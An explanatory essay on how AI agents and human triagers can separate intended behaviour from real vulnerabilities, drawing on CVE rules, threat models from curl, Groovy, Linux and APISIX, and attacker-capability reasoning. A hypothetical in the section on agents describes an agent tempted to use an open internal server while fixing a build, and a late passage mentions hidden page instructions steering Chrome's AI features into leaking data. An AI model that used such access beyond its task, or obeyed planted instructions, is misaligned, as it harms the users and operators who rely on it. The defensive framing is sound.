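# Teaching AI agents to tell intended system behaviour from exploitable flaws

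## What counts as a vulnerability, and who decides

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone violate a system's security policy, the written or unwritten rules for what the system should allow and forbid. Security researchers report suspected vulnerabilities to the software's makers, and many confirmed ones get a record in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Language models now search code, draft reports and help sort incoming reports. To do this well, they must distinguish flaws from behaviour that a system's owner wants or accepts, which is often impossible from the code alone.

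A small dispute from 2018 illustrates the difficulty. Python programmers use virtualenv to give each project its own set of software packages, so that projects on the same computer can use different versions of a library. Elder and Williams's *A Systematic Analysis of Debated Vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database*, a study of debates over that year's CVE records, describes a report of 30 September 2018 alleging that virtualenv allowed a "sandbox escape". A sandbox isolates untrusted code, and the reporter had opened an ordinary command shell from within a virtualenv environment. The early record, preserved in CXSecurity's *Vulnerability CVE-2018-17793* (2018), had a severity score of 10 out of 10.

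The maintainers did not deny that the shell opened, but answered that the Python interpreter inside a virtualenv should be able to run any code. In a reply that appears in Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-17793* (2018), they wrote of the supposed sandbox that "it's neither designed to nor does it provide any protection against malicious code". Three weeks into the argument, one participant complained that it was taking time away from real security issues and had become "a sort of DoS [denial of service] on our security infrastructure". The argument continued into 2019. The maintainers asked MITRE, the CVE Program's secretariat, to reject the record, which now carries a notice that the issuing body withdrew it because it was not a security issue. Others had to judge the same report for themselves. Rees (2019), in *user/py3-virtualenv*, closed a copy of it for the Adélie Linux distribution as "NOTABUG",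 while VulDB, a commercial database, rates it critical in *Virtualenv 16.0.0 Sandbox 7pk security*.

The virtualenv project did accept and fix later flaws. releasealert.dev's *pypa/virtualenv* lists several, including a command injection and a race condition that let another local user redirect files the tool was writing. A product's name doesn't settle whether a report describes a vulnerability. In October 2018 a reporter made much the same complaint about Sandboxie, a Windows program whose purpose really is isolation. According to GCVE's *CVE-2018-18748* (2018), the vendor disputed that report too, because the behaviour matched what the product should do. Judging either report requires knowing what the tool was meant to contain.

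### The definition and the policy inside it

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first concerns harm and requires "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability" as the result. This means someone reads or alters what they should not, or stops the product from working. The second concerns permission. The product's condition or behaviour must make it possible to break a security policy, which may be "explicit or implicit".

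That second half makes intent matter, because a policy is somebody's decision about what a system is for and whom it should keep out. The same code can run under different policies. A server that hands any file to any visitor is working properly if its owner runs a public archive, but is leaking data if the files are medical records. An "implicit" policy is harder to judge against because nobody wrote it down, so a reviewer has to infer it from the product's purpose, its documentation and what its users could fairly expect.

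Defining a vulnerability only by the harm it does still requires a judgement about what the system should allow. An older CVE definition, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database still quotes in *Vulnerabilities*, comes close to a harm-only definition. It covers a weakness in code that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out policy. But a loss of confidentiality presupposes a rule about who may read what. The score of 10 for virtualenv rested on a complete loss of all three properties, which makes sense only if the environment was supposed to restrict its own user. Other official definitions refer to intent explicitly. *Vulnerability*, by the coordination centre CERT/CC, repeats the second half of the CVE definition word for word and adds that a vulnerability is a "likely unintended feature". One of the definitions that NIST, the US standards institute,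 has collected is based on "an unintended behavior".

In August 1999 the CVE Editorial Board noted that no definition of a vulnerability satisfied the whole community, and it adopted two terms. A "universal vulnerability" was a problem under any common security policy with at least some requirements against attackers. One example was a state that lets an attacker run commands as another user. An "exposure" was a problem under only some reasonable policies. The Board's examples included running the finger service, which gives out information about users "though it works as advertised". The virtualenv report does not describe a universal vulnerability by the Board's definition, because the person who opened the shell was running commands as themselves.

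Policies can also change while the code stays the same. The current rules allow a CNA, an organisation with authority to assign CVE identifiers, to recognise a new vulnerability because computers have become powerful enough to break an old cipher, or because attitudes to unencrypted protocols have changed. The rules also require CNAs to use their own judgment on matters including whether an explicit or implicit policy has been violated.

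### The parties and the path of a report

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, a guide to coordinated disclosure, distinguishes the finder of a flaw, the reporter who notifies the vendor, the vendor who made the product, the deployer who must install the fix, and a coordinator who may help the others work together. One person or organisation often fills several roles. In open-source software, the vendor is usually a handful of maintainers. In a bug-bounty programme, a company publishes a scope, meaning the assets and kinds of finding it accepts, and pays for valid reports within it, often through a platform such as HackerOne.

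Many CNAs are themselves vendors, so the party that wrote the software often decides whether it is vulnerable. The CVE Program gives the CNA whose scope best fits the issue the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If the issue is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must make its own determination. When a vendor declares that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule for when a vendor declares that none exists, for example because the behaviour is intended. A CNA that cannot decide after an honest effort should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the issue under one name.

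curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks, offers a clear view of the path, since the project is its own CNA and publishes its procedure. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a reporter files on HackerOne, or on GitHub if the problem looks less than severe. A member of the security team acknowledges the report, and the team investigates the claims and either accepts the report or rejects it with an explanation. Problems of low or medium severity move to the public issue tracker. The team keeps serious ones private until a release contains the fix, requests a CVE identifier and publishes an advisory. Afterwards it discloses every report, valid or not. Where a bounty exists, payment comes last, after submission, validation and repair, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, describe the usual sequence.

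Triage, the first review of a report, is the step that concerns intent. In *The life of a curl security bug*, Stenberg (2017) lists, in order, the questions he and his colleagues ask. They first ask whether the report describes a bug at all, rather than documented behaviour or plain misuse. If it is a bug, they ask whether someone can abuse it or whether it puts users at risk in some other way. A report can therefore describe the program correctly, and even identify a real bug, but still fail triage.

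### False claims and by-design findings

Two kinds of rejected report need separate names, because different evidence exposes them. A false claim misdescribes the system's behaviour. In May 2025 a reporter told the curl project of a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, a recent web protocol, and supplied a proof of concept and debugger output. The curl team found that the function at the centre of the report did not exist in curl and that the reporter had faked the debugger session (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, admitted wasting far too much time on it.

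A by-design finding correctly describes behaviour that the owner intends or accepts. For example, text that curl fetches from a server and shows in a terminal may contain control sequences that move the cursor or change colours, and a malicious server can use them to mislead the reader. The curl project classes this as the program "working as designed", arguing that such sequences have many good uses and that a cautious user can save the file and view it by safer means.

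Running the software is a good way to catch a false claim. A reviewer builds the version named in the report, repeats the steps and checks whether the reported behaviour occurs. A true report may fail to reproduce on a different machine, and a rigged set-up may make a false one appear to work, but more care usually solves these problems. Running the software doesn't resolve a dispute over a by-design finding, because the reporter and the maintainers already agree on what the software does. However many times they repeated the steps in the virtualenv report and got a shell, they would still disagree about whether it was a vulnerability. They would need evidence of what the software is meant to do, such as documentation, a specification, a past decision, or a threat-model file in which the project states which attackers it defends against.

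Some of that evidence does sit beside the code, and language models can use it. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credits AI analysers with noticing when a comment disagrees with the code beneath it, or when code departs from a protocol's specification. The same article describes a case where this fell short. In May 2026 the curl team received an analysis of about 178,000 lines of its code by Mythos, a model from Anthropic. The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the team judged the last "just a bug". Stenberg calls the three false positives, but in the terms used here they are by-design findings, because they described the code correctly. According to its note on method, the analysis had checked each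 candidate against the source before recording it. That check could establish what the code did but not what curl promises its users, and four of the five findings failed at triage. Five findings from one project are a small sample, but rereading the code would not have removed the four that failed.

The balance between fabricated and accurate reports may be shifting. At a conference in early 2026, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing real flaws had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. curl had already ended its bounty that January because so many submissions were fabricated. Later that year, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". If fabrications keep declining, reviewers will spend more of their time on accurate reports whose status as vulnerabilities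 depends on policy.

### Weird machines: a theory of unintended states

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (December 2017), security researcher Thomas Dullien gives a careful account of what "unintended" means for a program. He starts from the point that nobody can define a software flaw without knowing what the flawless version would have been. He therefore begins with the intended machine, which is a finite-state machine. It consists of a set of states and rules for how each input moves the machine from one state to another and what it outputs. This machine doesn't exist physically, so the programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it.

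Every state of the real computer then falls into exactly one of three groups:

- Sane states represent some state of the intended machine.
- Transitory states occur partway through an intended step, and always lead on to a sane state whatever the attacker sends.
- Weird states are all the rest. They have no counterpart in the design.

Once an attacker has pushed the computer into a weird state, the program keeps applying its normal steps to data those steps were never meant to handle. The attacker's further inputs then act as instructions to an accidental computer, called the weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security property of the intended machine.

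Deciding what counts as a vulnerability also requires a separate definition of security properties, because many malfunctions harm nobody. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a 32-bit number, and reveals a secret only in return for its password. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess, so the probability of obtaining a given secret after sending n messages must not exceed n / 2³².

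Dullien writes this server in two ways and lets an attacker flip one bit of main memory at any moment. The version that stores its pairs in linked lists leaks a secret. The version that uses a plain array does not, because an attacker who can't flip bits would need at most 10,000 extra steps to match anything the bit-flipper achieves. Both versions can enter weird states, but only the linked-list version breaks the security property. curl's verdict of "just a bug" relies on the same distinction between a malfunction and a breach.

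The account defines "unintended" precisely, as a relation between a design and an implementation, but it takes the design as given. Dullien concedes that the intended machine for real software is "only implicitly specified", and that programmers often work from a specification that is incomplete or does not exist. The virtualenv dispute is entirely about what the intended machine is. A computer with an open shell is in a sane state if the intended machine lets Python start any program that its user could start, but the same memory contents are a breach if the intended machine confines Python. The account also defines a security property as something true of the intended machine, so a design that never included some protection has no such property to break, however badly users need it. CERT/CC, by contrast, counts design decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities.

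In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) tried to define exploits without relying on the programmer's mental model. They use the meaning of the program in its original, high-level language as the standard for secure behaviour. An attack on the compiled program is an exploit if no surrounding code in the original language could have produced the same behaviour. In one example, the original program accepts only a whole number as a user's identifier and returns only that user's data, while the compiled version accepts any text and can return the whole table.

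This definition gives definite answers, but some of them are odd. In the paper's example, a login function in C has a built-in password, and a certain input makes the function print it. The definition does not class this as an exploit, because nothing in the C language protects the constant and other C code could have printed the same text. But a program that merely runs out of memory can count as exploited, because the idealised language has no memory limit. A language's rules are a usable stand-in for intent where the programmer relied on them for protection, but they don't specify whether a particular string was a secret.

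### Where an agent meets the question

An agent, here a language model that acts through tools, can face this problem in two situations. It may be looking for flaws or triaging other people's reports, as Mythos was with curl. In that case the question is explicit, someone will review the answer, and the project's policy is often available. Or the agent may come upon a flaw while doing something else. For example, while repairing a failed software build, it might notice that an internal server accepts any password. Nobody has asked it for a security judgment, and using the open server may be the quickest way to finish the job. The team may have left a test machine open on purpose, or may be exposing customers' data by mistake, and a successful login would look the same in both cases.

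## Written threat models and lists of what is not a vulnerability

Some projects settle in advance what counts as a vulnerability by publishing a threat model, which states what they defend and against whom. Many also keep an exclusion list, which names the kinds of report they will not treat as vulnerabilities. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, encourages them to publish a threat model and suggests questions for it to cover. These include whether the logs are safe to show to someone with read-only access or may contain credentials, whether an administrator of the web interface can also run commands on the server, and whether it matters if a stranger can learn which usernames exist.

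Written threat models vary in length. The one for the Apache Commons libraries amounts to a warning not to pass them possibly malicious input unless the documentation allows it, while Apache Airflow's describes at length what each role can do.

### Routing a finding

Apache Magpie (2026) is a set of instructions and tools for agents that help maintainers with work such as security triage. Its threat model includes a short guide for triagers, who first identify the component and check that the project supports it. They then list the inputs that the reported attack relies on and how far the software trusts each one, and compare the attacker in the report with the attackers in the model. Finally, they check whether the behaviour violates a promised property and whether a disclaimer covers it. A violated promise leads to a private report and a fix. Some other findings become ordinary public improvements,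 and others are closed with a reference to the passage that excludes them. If the triager can't reach a single answer from the document, they label the finding a "model gap" and escalate it.

Magpie's model follows a rubric from Alpha-Omega, an initiative that funds open-source security work. Several other Apache projects use a similar structure, including Apache Groovy, a scripting language that runs on the Java virtual machine. Groovy programs can read files, start other programs and evaluate text as code, so a scanner looking for dangerous operations will find them throughout the source. The maintainers wrote their *THREAT_MODEL.md* for people who triage reports and for "automated code-scanning tools (and the people reading their output)". It mainly distinguishes data from code. An application's developer decides whether to let Groovy run an attacker's text as a script, but if the application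 passes the text only as data, Groovy must not turn it into code.

Suppose a scanner reports that a small, very deeply nested JSON document makes Groovy's JSON parser run out of stack space. The parser is meant to read untrusted documents. The attacker supplies data to an application built with Groovy, and the threat model's closed list of what such an attacker can do includes sending deeply nested data. A finding that also required control of the application's configuration would fail at this step.

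The relevant promise is that parsing produces only plain values, such as numbers, text and lists, and never creates an object of a type that the document names. Deep nesting does not break that promise, which explicitly excludes resource exhaustion. The finding therefore does not get the label VALID, which would mean a private report and a published advisory. Scanners should normally discount denial of service through malformed input, but the maintainers make an exception for Groovy's own data parsers, so the finding is not closed either. It gets the label VALID-HARDENING, which is for behaviour that is by design and does not merit a CVE identifier, but that the project chooses to improve publicly.

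The maintainers still improved the parser, which from version 6.0.0 rejects documents nested more than 1,000 levels deep unless a developer changes the limit. The older release lines lack this limit, and under the threat model application developers are responsible for restricting the depth of untrusted JSON. Users of those versions therefore have reason to check their own code after the finding, even though Groovy will not issue an advisory.

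Small changes to the facts would change the result. A JSON document that made the parser create an object it specifies would break the promise, and the maintainers give that an indicative severity of critical. But they would close as by design a report that someone had bypassed SecureASTCustomizer, a filter that blocks chosen language constructs in scripts. Groovy's maintainers list such features as "false friends", and the filter's own documentation warns that it is not a complete security solution. Without that warning, the bypass might look like the most serious of these findings, because the filter has "secure" in its name.

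These exclusions are defaults, so the maintainers still assess each report before closing it and look for cases where a developer who followed the documented practices would be at risk. Scanners are likewise instructed to pass on ambiguous findings as threat-model gaps rather than silently drop them.

### Who stands behind each claim

A threat model is useful evidence of intent only if the people who set the policy agree with it. Groovy's maintainers therefore tag each substantial claim in their threat model with its provenance. "Documented" means published documentation or the source code backs the claim. "Maintainer" means the project management committee, the group that runs an Apache project, has confirmed it. "Inferred" means someone reached the claim by reasoning and the committee has not yet confirmed it.

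An inferred claim is weaker because its author may have had no more evidence than the scanner has. An agent that dismisses a finding because of such a claim is relying on another reader's guess about what the maintainers wanted, and that reader may have been a language model. Apache JMeter's *docs* (2026), the change that added a threat model to this load-testing tool, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as a co-author. The foundation's security team dated its first draft 2 June 2026, and by 4 June two members of JMeter's committee had reviewed it. The revised version had roughly 10 documented claims, 20 maintainer claims and 6 inferred ones, and linked each inferred claim to an open question. One reviewer also corrected an error in the first draft about which network addresses JMeter's remote server listens on.

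Magpie's maintainers turn the difference into a rule that an inferred claim never justifies closing a report. Under their "strict" policy, an unratified assumption doesn't justify it either. Such claims can only be grounds for sending the report to a person. The rule makes sense if wrongly closing a report does more harm than wrongly escalating one, since an escalation takes up some of a reviewer's time while a wrong closure can leave users exposed.

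The "documented" tag also needs care because projects define it differently. Magpie reserves it for statements in files that maintainers wrote, while Groovy also allows it for claims that someone has verified in the source. Verifying a claim in the source establishes how the code behaves but not whether that behaviour is intended, as was also true of Mythos's check of its curl findings.

JMeter's threat model includes a rule that its code doesn't enforce. Test plans may contain arbitrary code, so a plan that does harm when a user runs it is not a vulnerability in JMeter. But the committee does treat it as a vulnerability if merely opening a plan runs code from outside the JMeter distribution. It acknowledges that the current loader doesn't prevent this, and calls the protection "aspirational". A reviewer with only the code would see an unrestricted loader in a tool that exists to run other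 people's code, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the behaviour was intended.

### The Linux kernel's document

The Linux kernel's developers published a threat model in May 2026 because they were receiving too many misdirected reports. Tarreau (2026), who introduced it in the patch *Documentation*, blamed automated bug-finding tools for a rise in security reports, most of which described ordinary bugs. Misdirected reports take up the security team's time. They can also lead to worse fixes, because a small private group has fewer people to test a change or notice a use it would break.

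Willy Tarreau typed the first version of the document in three hours, according to his earlier message, *Re*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, had suggested giving the threat model its own file. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the patches on 12 May in a reply to Tarreau's cover letter, *Documentation*, and Linus Torvalds merged them three days later. According to the merge message in *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, Corbet was in a hurry on the theory that some bug reporters might actually read the document.

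The Linux kernel promises two main kinds of protection by default. Ordinary users can keep their files, memory, running programs and communications private from other ordinary users. Users without special privileges cannot alter the kernel, take over the network configuration, or crash or hang the machine. A bug that breaks these protections is a security breach, but a bug that helps only after an attacker has already broken one of them is a "weakness". Apart from exclusions for users who already hold the necessary privileges, the current list of problems that are not vulnerabilities includes:

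- outdated kernels, experimental drivers, debugging features and settings that explicitly reduce protection;
- attacks that work only in laboratory conditions or need an unrealistic number of attempts;
- ways around extra hardening measures with no demonstrated route to an exploit;
- small leaks of data that the attacker cannot choose, and leaks of kernel memory addresses;
- faults that arise when a device or storage medium violates its specification;
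- attacks that need physical access, unless the administrator has configured a defence against them.

The developers still want to hear about these problems where the kernel could do better, but they handle them as regular bugs.

The entry on devices and media has grown since May. The original patch said that bugs triggered by maliciously crafted file-system images are "generally" not security bugs. The current version drops "generally" and adds devices that report impossible values or a false identity. The reasoning is that mounting a disk is a privileged operation, so the administrator is responsible for what gets mounted. This is less convincing for a desktop system that mounts USB sticks automatically. According to the kernel document, distributions have their own threat models, so a distribution's model could cover a crafted stick even though the kernel's does not.

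In his patch, Tarreau also advised people to report a bug privately if they were unsure whether it qualified. But he told anyone who had found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. He also told them to withhold the code that reproduces it. An agent that finds a borderline bug therefore gets conflicting instructions. Tarreau was unhappy that the guidance on choosing between public and private reporting was spread across several sections, and planned to rework it.

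The document describes the kernel as letting local users "get a fair share of the available resources". On 9 June, Askar Safin (2026), in *Re*, pointed out that, read literally, this would make an unfair scheduler (the component that divides processor time between programs) a security bug to report to the private list. Safin doubted that Tarreau had meant this. Greg KH (2026), in *Re*, then told readers to use their best judgement and added that "this isn't a legal document". Some of the other answers were firmer: an unprivileged process that can crash the system is a security bug, but a process that uses up the memory because nobody set a limit is the distribution's problem.

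The text gives some support to both readings of "fair share". The phrase comes from a general description of the kernel and doesn't appear in the list of guaranteed protections. But a later sentence classes any bug that violates "the principles above" as a security breach, without specifying which of the preceding paragraphs contain principles. The last exclusion, which covers anything an administrator can prevent with proper permissions and limits, would rule out many complaints about the scheduler. A program that matches findings against individual sentences might not reach Kroah-Hartman's conclusion, though an experienced kernel developer probably would easily. The current version still contains "fair share", but corrects the path to the kernel log that Safin had also questioned.

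### Exclusion lists, trust boundaries and extra protections

curl's disclosure policy is built around exclusions. It names sixteen kinds of problem that are not security issues, including small memory leaks, transfers that never end and certain crashes that a malicious server can cause. Each entry comes with its reasoning. A never-ending transfer does not count, for instance, because applications already need some way to deal with stalled connections. Reasons of this kind help a reader to judge cases that the list doesn't mention, and one AI-assisted scan of curl used the policy to demote some of its own findings.

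The threat model for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, treats the operating system and the developer's own code as trusted, but not data that arrives over the network or the contents of files that a program opens. Denial of service counts as a vulnerability only if the attacker uses far fewer resources than the server does and routinely restarting the process does not fix the problem.

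The documents differ on whether a crash caused by an attacker counts as a vulnerability. If a malicious server crashes curl by making it follow a null pointer, the project treats that as an ordinary bug. Groovy's maintainers treat the stack overflow in their JSON parser as a hardening issue. An ordinary user who crashes the Linux kernel has found a security bug, while in Node.js the classification depends on the resources involved and on recovery. The difference may be partly because a crash in curl often ends only one person's transfer, while a kernel crash stops everybody's work on the machine. An agent that learned from curl's decisions that crashes are harmless would badly misjudge crashes in Linux.

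Microsoft's security servicing criteria for Windows separate the boundaries that the company promises to defend from protections that only make attacks harder. Microsoft aims to release a security update for a reported flaw if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough to justify the update. Otherwise, it considers a fix for a later version of Windows. Boundaries include those between ordinary programs and the kernel, between different users, and between a virtual machine and its host. The security features that Microsoft commits to defend include BitLocker, which encrypts disks.

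Other measures count as "defence in depth". One is address space layout randomisation, which puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory. Another is User Account Control, which asks for confirmation before a program gets administrator rights. Bypassing one of these measures does not normally qualify for a security update by itself, although a user who clicks on a User Account Control prompt might reasonably take it for a security boundary. The Linux developers treat failures of their hardening measures similarly.

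Microsoft's second question also limits what an agent can learn from past decisions. The company may decline to issue an update for a flaw that crosses a boundary because the flaw is not severe enough, so the absence of an update doesn't establish that the behaviour was intended.

### Finding and reading the files

A threat model only helps reviewers who find it. By May 2026, around 500 repositories were known to include a threat-model file, under names such as *THREAT-MODEL.md*, *threat_model.md* and *ThreatModel.md*, sometimes three directories deep. This count comes from a collection of examples, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is. Because the names and locations vary, a tool can't check one fixed location and conclude that a project has no policy. JMeter's maintainers address this with an *AGENTS.md* file, which coding agents commonly read first. Its single line points to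 the security policy, which links to the threat model.

Machine-readable versions are less developed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format called SECURITY-INSIGHTS that has included fields for in-scope and out-of-scope findings for a couple of years, but in May 2026 it was hard to find a scanner that used them. Apache Groovy publishes a structured companion to its threat model in its own format, so a tool written for it would not automatically be able to read another project's file. The companion is also marked "draft-for-pmc-review", although it lists several positions as confirmed by the committee. The maintainers give the prose version final authority, so an agent should check the structured file against it before closing a finding. Magpie has not yet produced a structured version.

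Scanning services may keep threat models too. In *Improving the threat model*, OpenAI advises users of its Codex Security scanner to edit the threat model first if the results miss the areas they care about. Users make these edits in the scanner's web interface, and the changes affect later scans. Two scans of identical code could therefore use different threat models, so a reader of the results would need to know which one applied to each.

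The best evidence that written threat models make scanning more efficient comes from the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026). Seventy-five project committees, with more than 180 repositories, signed up to write threat models, and the foundation's security team checked each one against the code. In August 2026 the foundation scanned 230 repositories in three days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the model did less work rediscovering documented design decisions. Maintainers could also restrict the results to findings inside their threat model. The foundation has not published how many findings this removed, or how many of those a second reviewer would have kept, so the published results don't show whether the exclusions were right.

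### Defining a flaw away

The people who write a threat model are usually the ones who would have to fix the flaws. They could exclude flaws that are embarrassing or would be expensive to fix, and an agent that followed the document faithfully would then help hide real problems. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, illustrates the incentive. It advises maintainers to record forbidden configurations partly so that they can cite the record when they reject a report.

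In December 2020, Wang (2020), in *CVE-2020-13945*, announced a low-severity vulnerability in four releases of Apache APISIX, a gateway that directs traffic to other services. If a user enabled the administration interface and removed the rules limiting which addresses could reach it, anyone with the default access key could access the management data. In its current threat model, Apache APISIX (2026) classes both an unchanged default key and a widened address list as operator misconfiguration, and closes reports that depend on them. The maintainers promise that the interface will reject requests without a valid key, but the default key counts as valid.

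They defend the exclusion by pointing out that the sample configuration warns users to replace the key before production. That may be a good reason to make the operator responsible, but the exclusion still changes what the project counts as a vulnerability. A reviewer who saw only the 2026 document would not know that the project had once issued an advisory for something very similar. The threat model does limit the effect on older releases, because maintainers judge a report against the policy that applied to the affected release.

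Several replies partly answer the objection. People can criticise a published exclusion, as Safin's questions to the kernel developers illustrate, whereas an unwritten policy can change from one report to the next without anyone noticing. Operators also learn from published exclusions which protections they must supply themselves. The Apache Software Foundation recommends that whoever deploys the software write a threat model for the whole system, using the models of its components as input. Projects can also still act on problems they exclude. The foundation suggests that they keep welcoming reports about protections they aim for but don't guarantee, and Groovy's maintainers can promote an excluded finding if it would surprise a careful developer.

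These replies depend on the owner's good faith. Magpie's maintainers added a check that depends on it less. They took about 40 items from the project's history, including past issues and scanner alerts, and classified them "blind" under the draft threat model. Three draft claims would have closed reports of problems that the project had fixed. One listed the development tools as unsupported, which would have excluded a flaw that let a test runner follow links out of its sandbox. The maintainers narrowed all three, then narrowed two more after further review found that they would have closed reports about protections the project promises.

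The order of Magpie's rules makes such mistakes easy. The first matching rule decides the outcome, and the rule for a violated promise comes after the rules for unsupported components, trusted inputs, excluded attackers and disclaimed properties. A disclaimer that is slightly too broad therefore overrides the promise it overlaps with, and a triager who follows the rules correctly will close a valid report.

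A backtest of this kind on APISIX would have found the 2020 advisory, and the maintainers would have had to narrow the exclusion or explain the change. But a backtest compares the document only with problems that the project already chose to fix. If maintainers have always dismissed a certain kind of flaw, the backtest will not flag an exclusion that dismisses it again. Magpie had no published advisories to include, so its test used only its own issues, code changes and alerts. Outsiders can supply some of the missing cases, because the CVE rules do not give a vendor the final decision on a public issue.

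## What the attacker must already have and what the flaw adds

If a project has no threat model, or has one that doesn't settle the matter, a triager can still compare what the attacker can do before and after the attack. If the attack gives them nothing new, or nothing that the system was supposed to keep from them, the report does not describe a vulnerability, even if every detail is accurate.

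The CVE Program has a rule to this effect, numbered 4.1.2. CNAs should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. Examples of impact are "an increase in access for an attacker", a decrease in availability, or another violation of security policy. The comparison behind the rule is easy to write in set notation:

- B is the set of things the attacker can do before using the reported flaw.
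- A is the set of things they can do afterwards.
- F is the set of things the security policy forbids them to do.

The flaw adds A \ B, meaning the members of A that are not in B. It has a security impact if at least one of these new abilities is forbidden:

(A \ B) ∩ F ≠ ∅

Suppose an employee can read their own payslip on a company website, and a flaw also lets them read their colleagues' payslips and see the server's clock. Both abilities are new, but only reading colleagues' payslips is forbidden, so a flaw that revealed only the time would have no security impact. Being able to crash the website would also count as an ability, so the formula covers availability too.

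Someone still has to decide what belongs in F, so the formula doesn't remove the problem of intent. But if A \ B is empty, people don't need to agree about F. In the virtualenv dispute, for example, the shell gave the user no new abilities. People can also disagree about B, and Elder and Williams found that the conditions for an attack were the most common subject of the disputes they studied.

### Prerequisites and consequences

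According to Google's *What is a security vulnerability?*, the company's reviewers judge a report by whether it describes an attack that Google needs to address, not by whether it fits a definition of a vulnerability. Google's *Write down the attack scenario* asks reporters to state who would exploit the flaw, how, and what they would gain. One reporter had shown only that Google's version of SAML, a login standard, departed from one part of a 300-page specification, and the reviewers took a long time to work out what this meant for security.

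A common mistake is to attribute to the flaw something the attacker could already do. In Google's example, someone who can run code on a user's machine can steal the user's credentials. The same theft belongs in B if the reported attack starts with the attacker running code there, and in A \ B if the flaw is what lets them run it.

Behaviour that is dangerous on one system can be harmless on another, and overlooking this is another mistake. Being able to upload files to a web server can be a serious flaw, but it is also what Google Drive is for. Even running code as root, the account with full control of a Unix-like system, "might actually be a service provided to users". For instance, a company that rents out virtual machines may give each customer root access to their own machine, but a customer who gets root access to someone else's has found a vulnerability. The command prompt could look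 the same in both cases, so an agent that reports "root access obtained" also needs to establish whose machine it is on.

### Maxims for triage

Reviewers see the same mistakes so often that they have sayings for them. Raymond Chen, who writes a Microsoft blog about Windows, files many mistaken vulnerability reports under a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023), the reported attack starts with editing a settings file in the victim's profile so that a program the victim runs will load a harmful plug-in. An attacker who can change the victim's files is already past the security boundary. Another post on the blog includes the joke "Code execution leads to code execution", about an attack that requires the victim to run a program supplied by the attacker.

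In April 2026, William Woodruff published "Brocards for vulnerability triage", a collection named after the short maxims that lawyers use. It cites Gaynor's *Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Vulnerability*, which borrows from the rule that a US court can dismiss a lawsuit if the facts alleged, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong. Gaynor recommends that triagers first ask how a report violates their threat model, because many invalid reports would violate no threat model "even if every word is true". Such reports are by-design findings. Woodruff, whom Valsorda quoted in June 2026, was triaging well over a dozen reports a week, and many described a real defect with an unclear impact.

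In May 2026, the developer Andrew Nesbitt reported on an AI-assisted scan of curl he had run, which demoted some of its own findings. One scanner found that a configuration file of about 150,000 lines could crash curl. It reproduced the crash but filed it as an ordinary bug, with the note "trigger requires user to run curl with attacker-supplied config or args". The curl policy excludes such cases because an attacker who can get someone to run a crafted curl command could instead get them to run a command that deletes their files.

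That reasoning works for a person typing at a terminal. But a website might build curl's configuration from text that visitors submit, without letting them run any other command. The crash could then give visitors a new ability, though the flaw would probably be the website's responsibility rather than curl's. The scanner's conclusion was right for curl, but an agent reviewing the website would have to fill in B again.

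### Physical attacks, floods and imperfect defences

Several exclusions in the CVE rules follow from the same comparison. Under rule 4.1.4, a physical attack is not normally a vulnerability, because someone holding a device can already steal it, break it or connect equipment to its circuits. *A fork is an easy-to-find nonstandard USB device* (Chen, 2006) discusses a report that a specially made USB device could crash Windows. The reporter wanted it treated as critical, but a person who can reach the USB port can already cause trouble with an ordinary object such as a fork.

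The exclusion does not apply if the product has a security feature, supported claim or policy that defends against the physical attack. For example, a phone may erase its data after too many wrong passwords, or a computer may start only with components it recognises. A way around either protection should count as a vulnerability, because the maker has put that ability in F even for someone holding the device.

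Rule 4.1.5 excludes denial of service by brute force, such as flooding a server with traffic or jamming a radio frequency. Anyone with enough bandwidth can overwhelm most servers, so a successful flood is little evidence of a flaw in a particular product. But CNAs may recognise a vulnerability if the product lacks common defences against such attacks, such as a limit on the resources a client can use. Under the rule, the CNA judges which defences are common.

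Rule 4.1.6 covers tools that detect attacks or make them harder but cannot stop them all. Getting past one is not normally a vulnerability, unless the tool's technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. For example, Chrome's Safe Browsing feature warns users about sites on a list of known malicious sites. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, a malicious site missing from the list is not a security bug, because no list can be complete, but it is a security bug if a listed site gets past the warning page without the user doing anything.

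Chrome's AI features also have guardrails meant to keep their output safe. Chromium's developers do not regard these as a security boundary, so a user who gets inappropriate text out of a feature has not found a vulnerability. It is also not a vulnerability if a web page makes an AI feature produce a link that would leak information if the user followed it, because web pages can already contain such links. But the developers may accept a report that instructions hidden in a page made an AI feature leak information or act in ways the user did not intend.

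### Attackers who already control the machine

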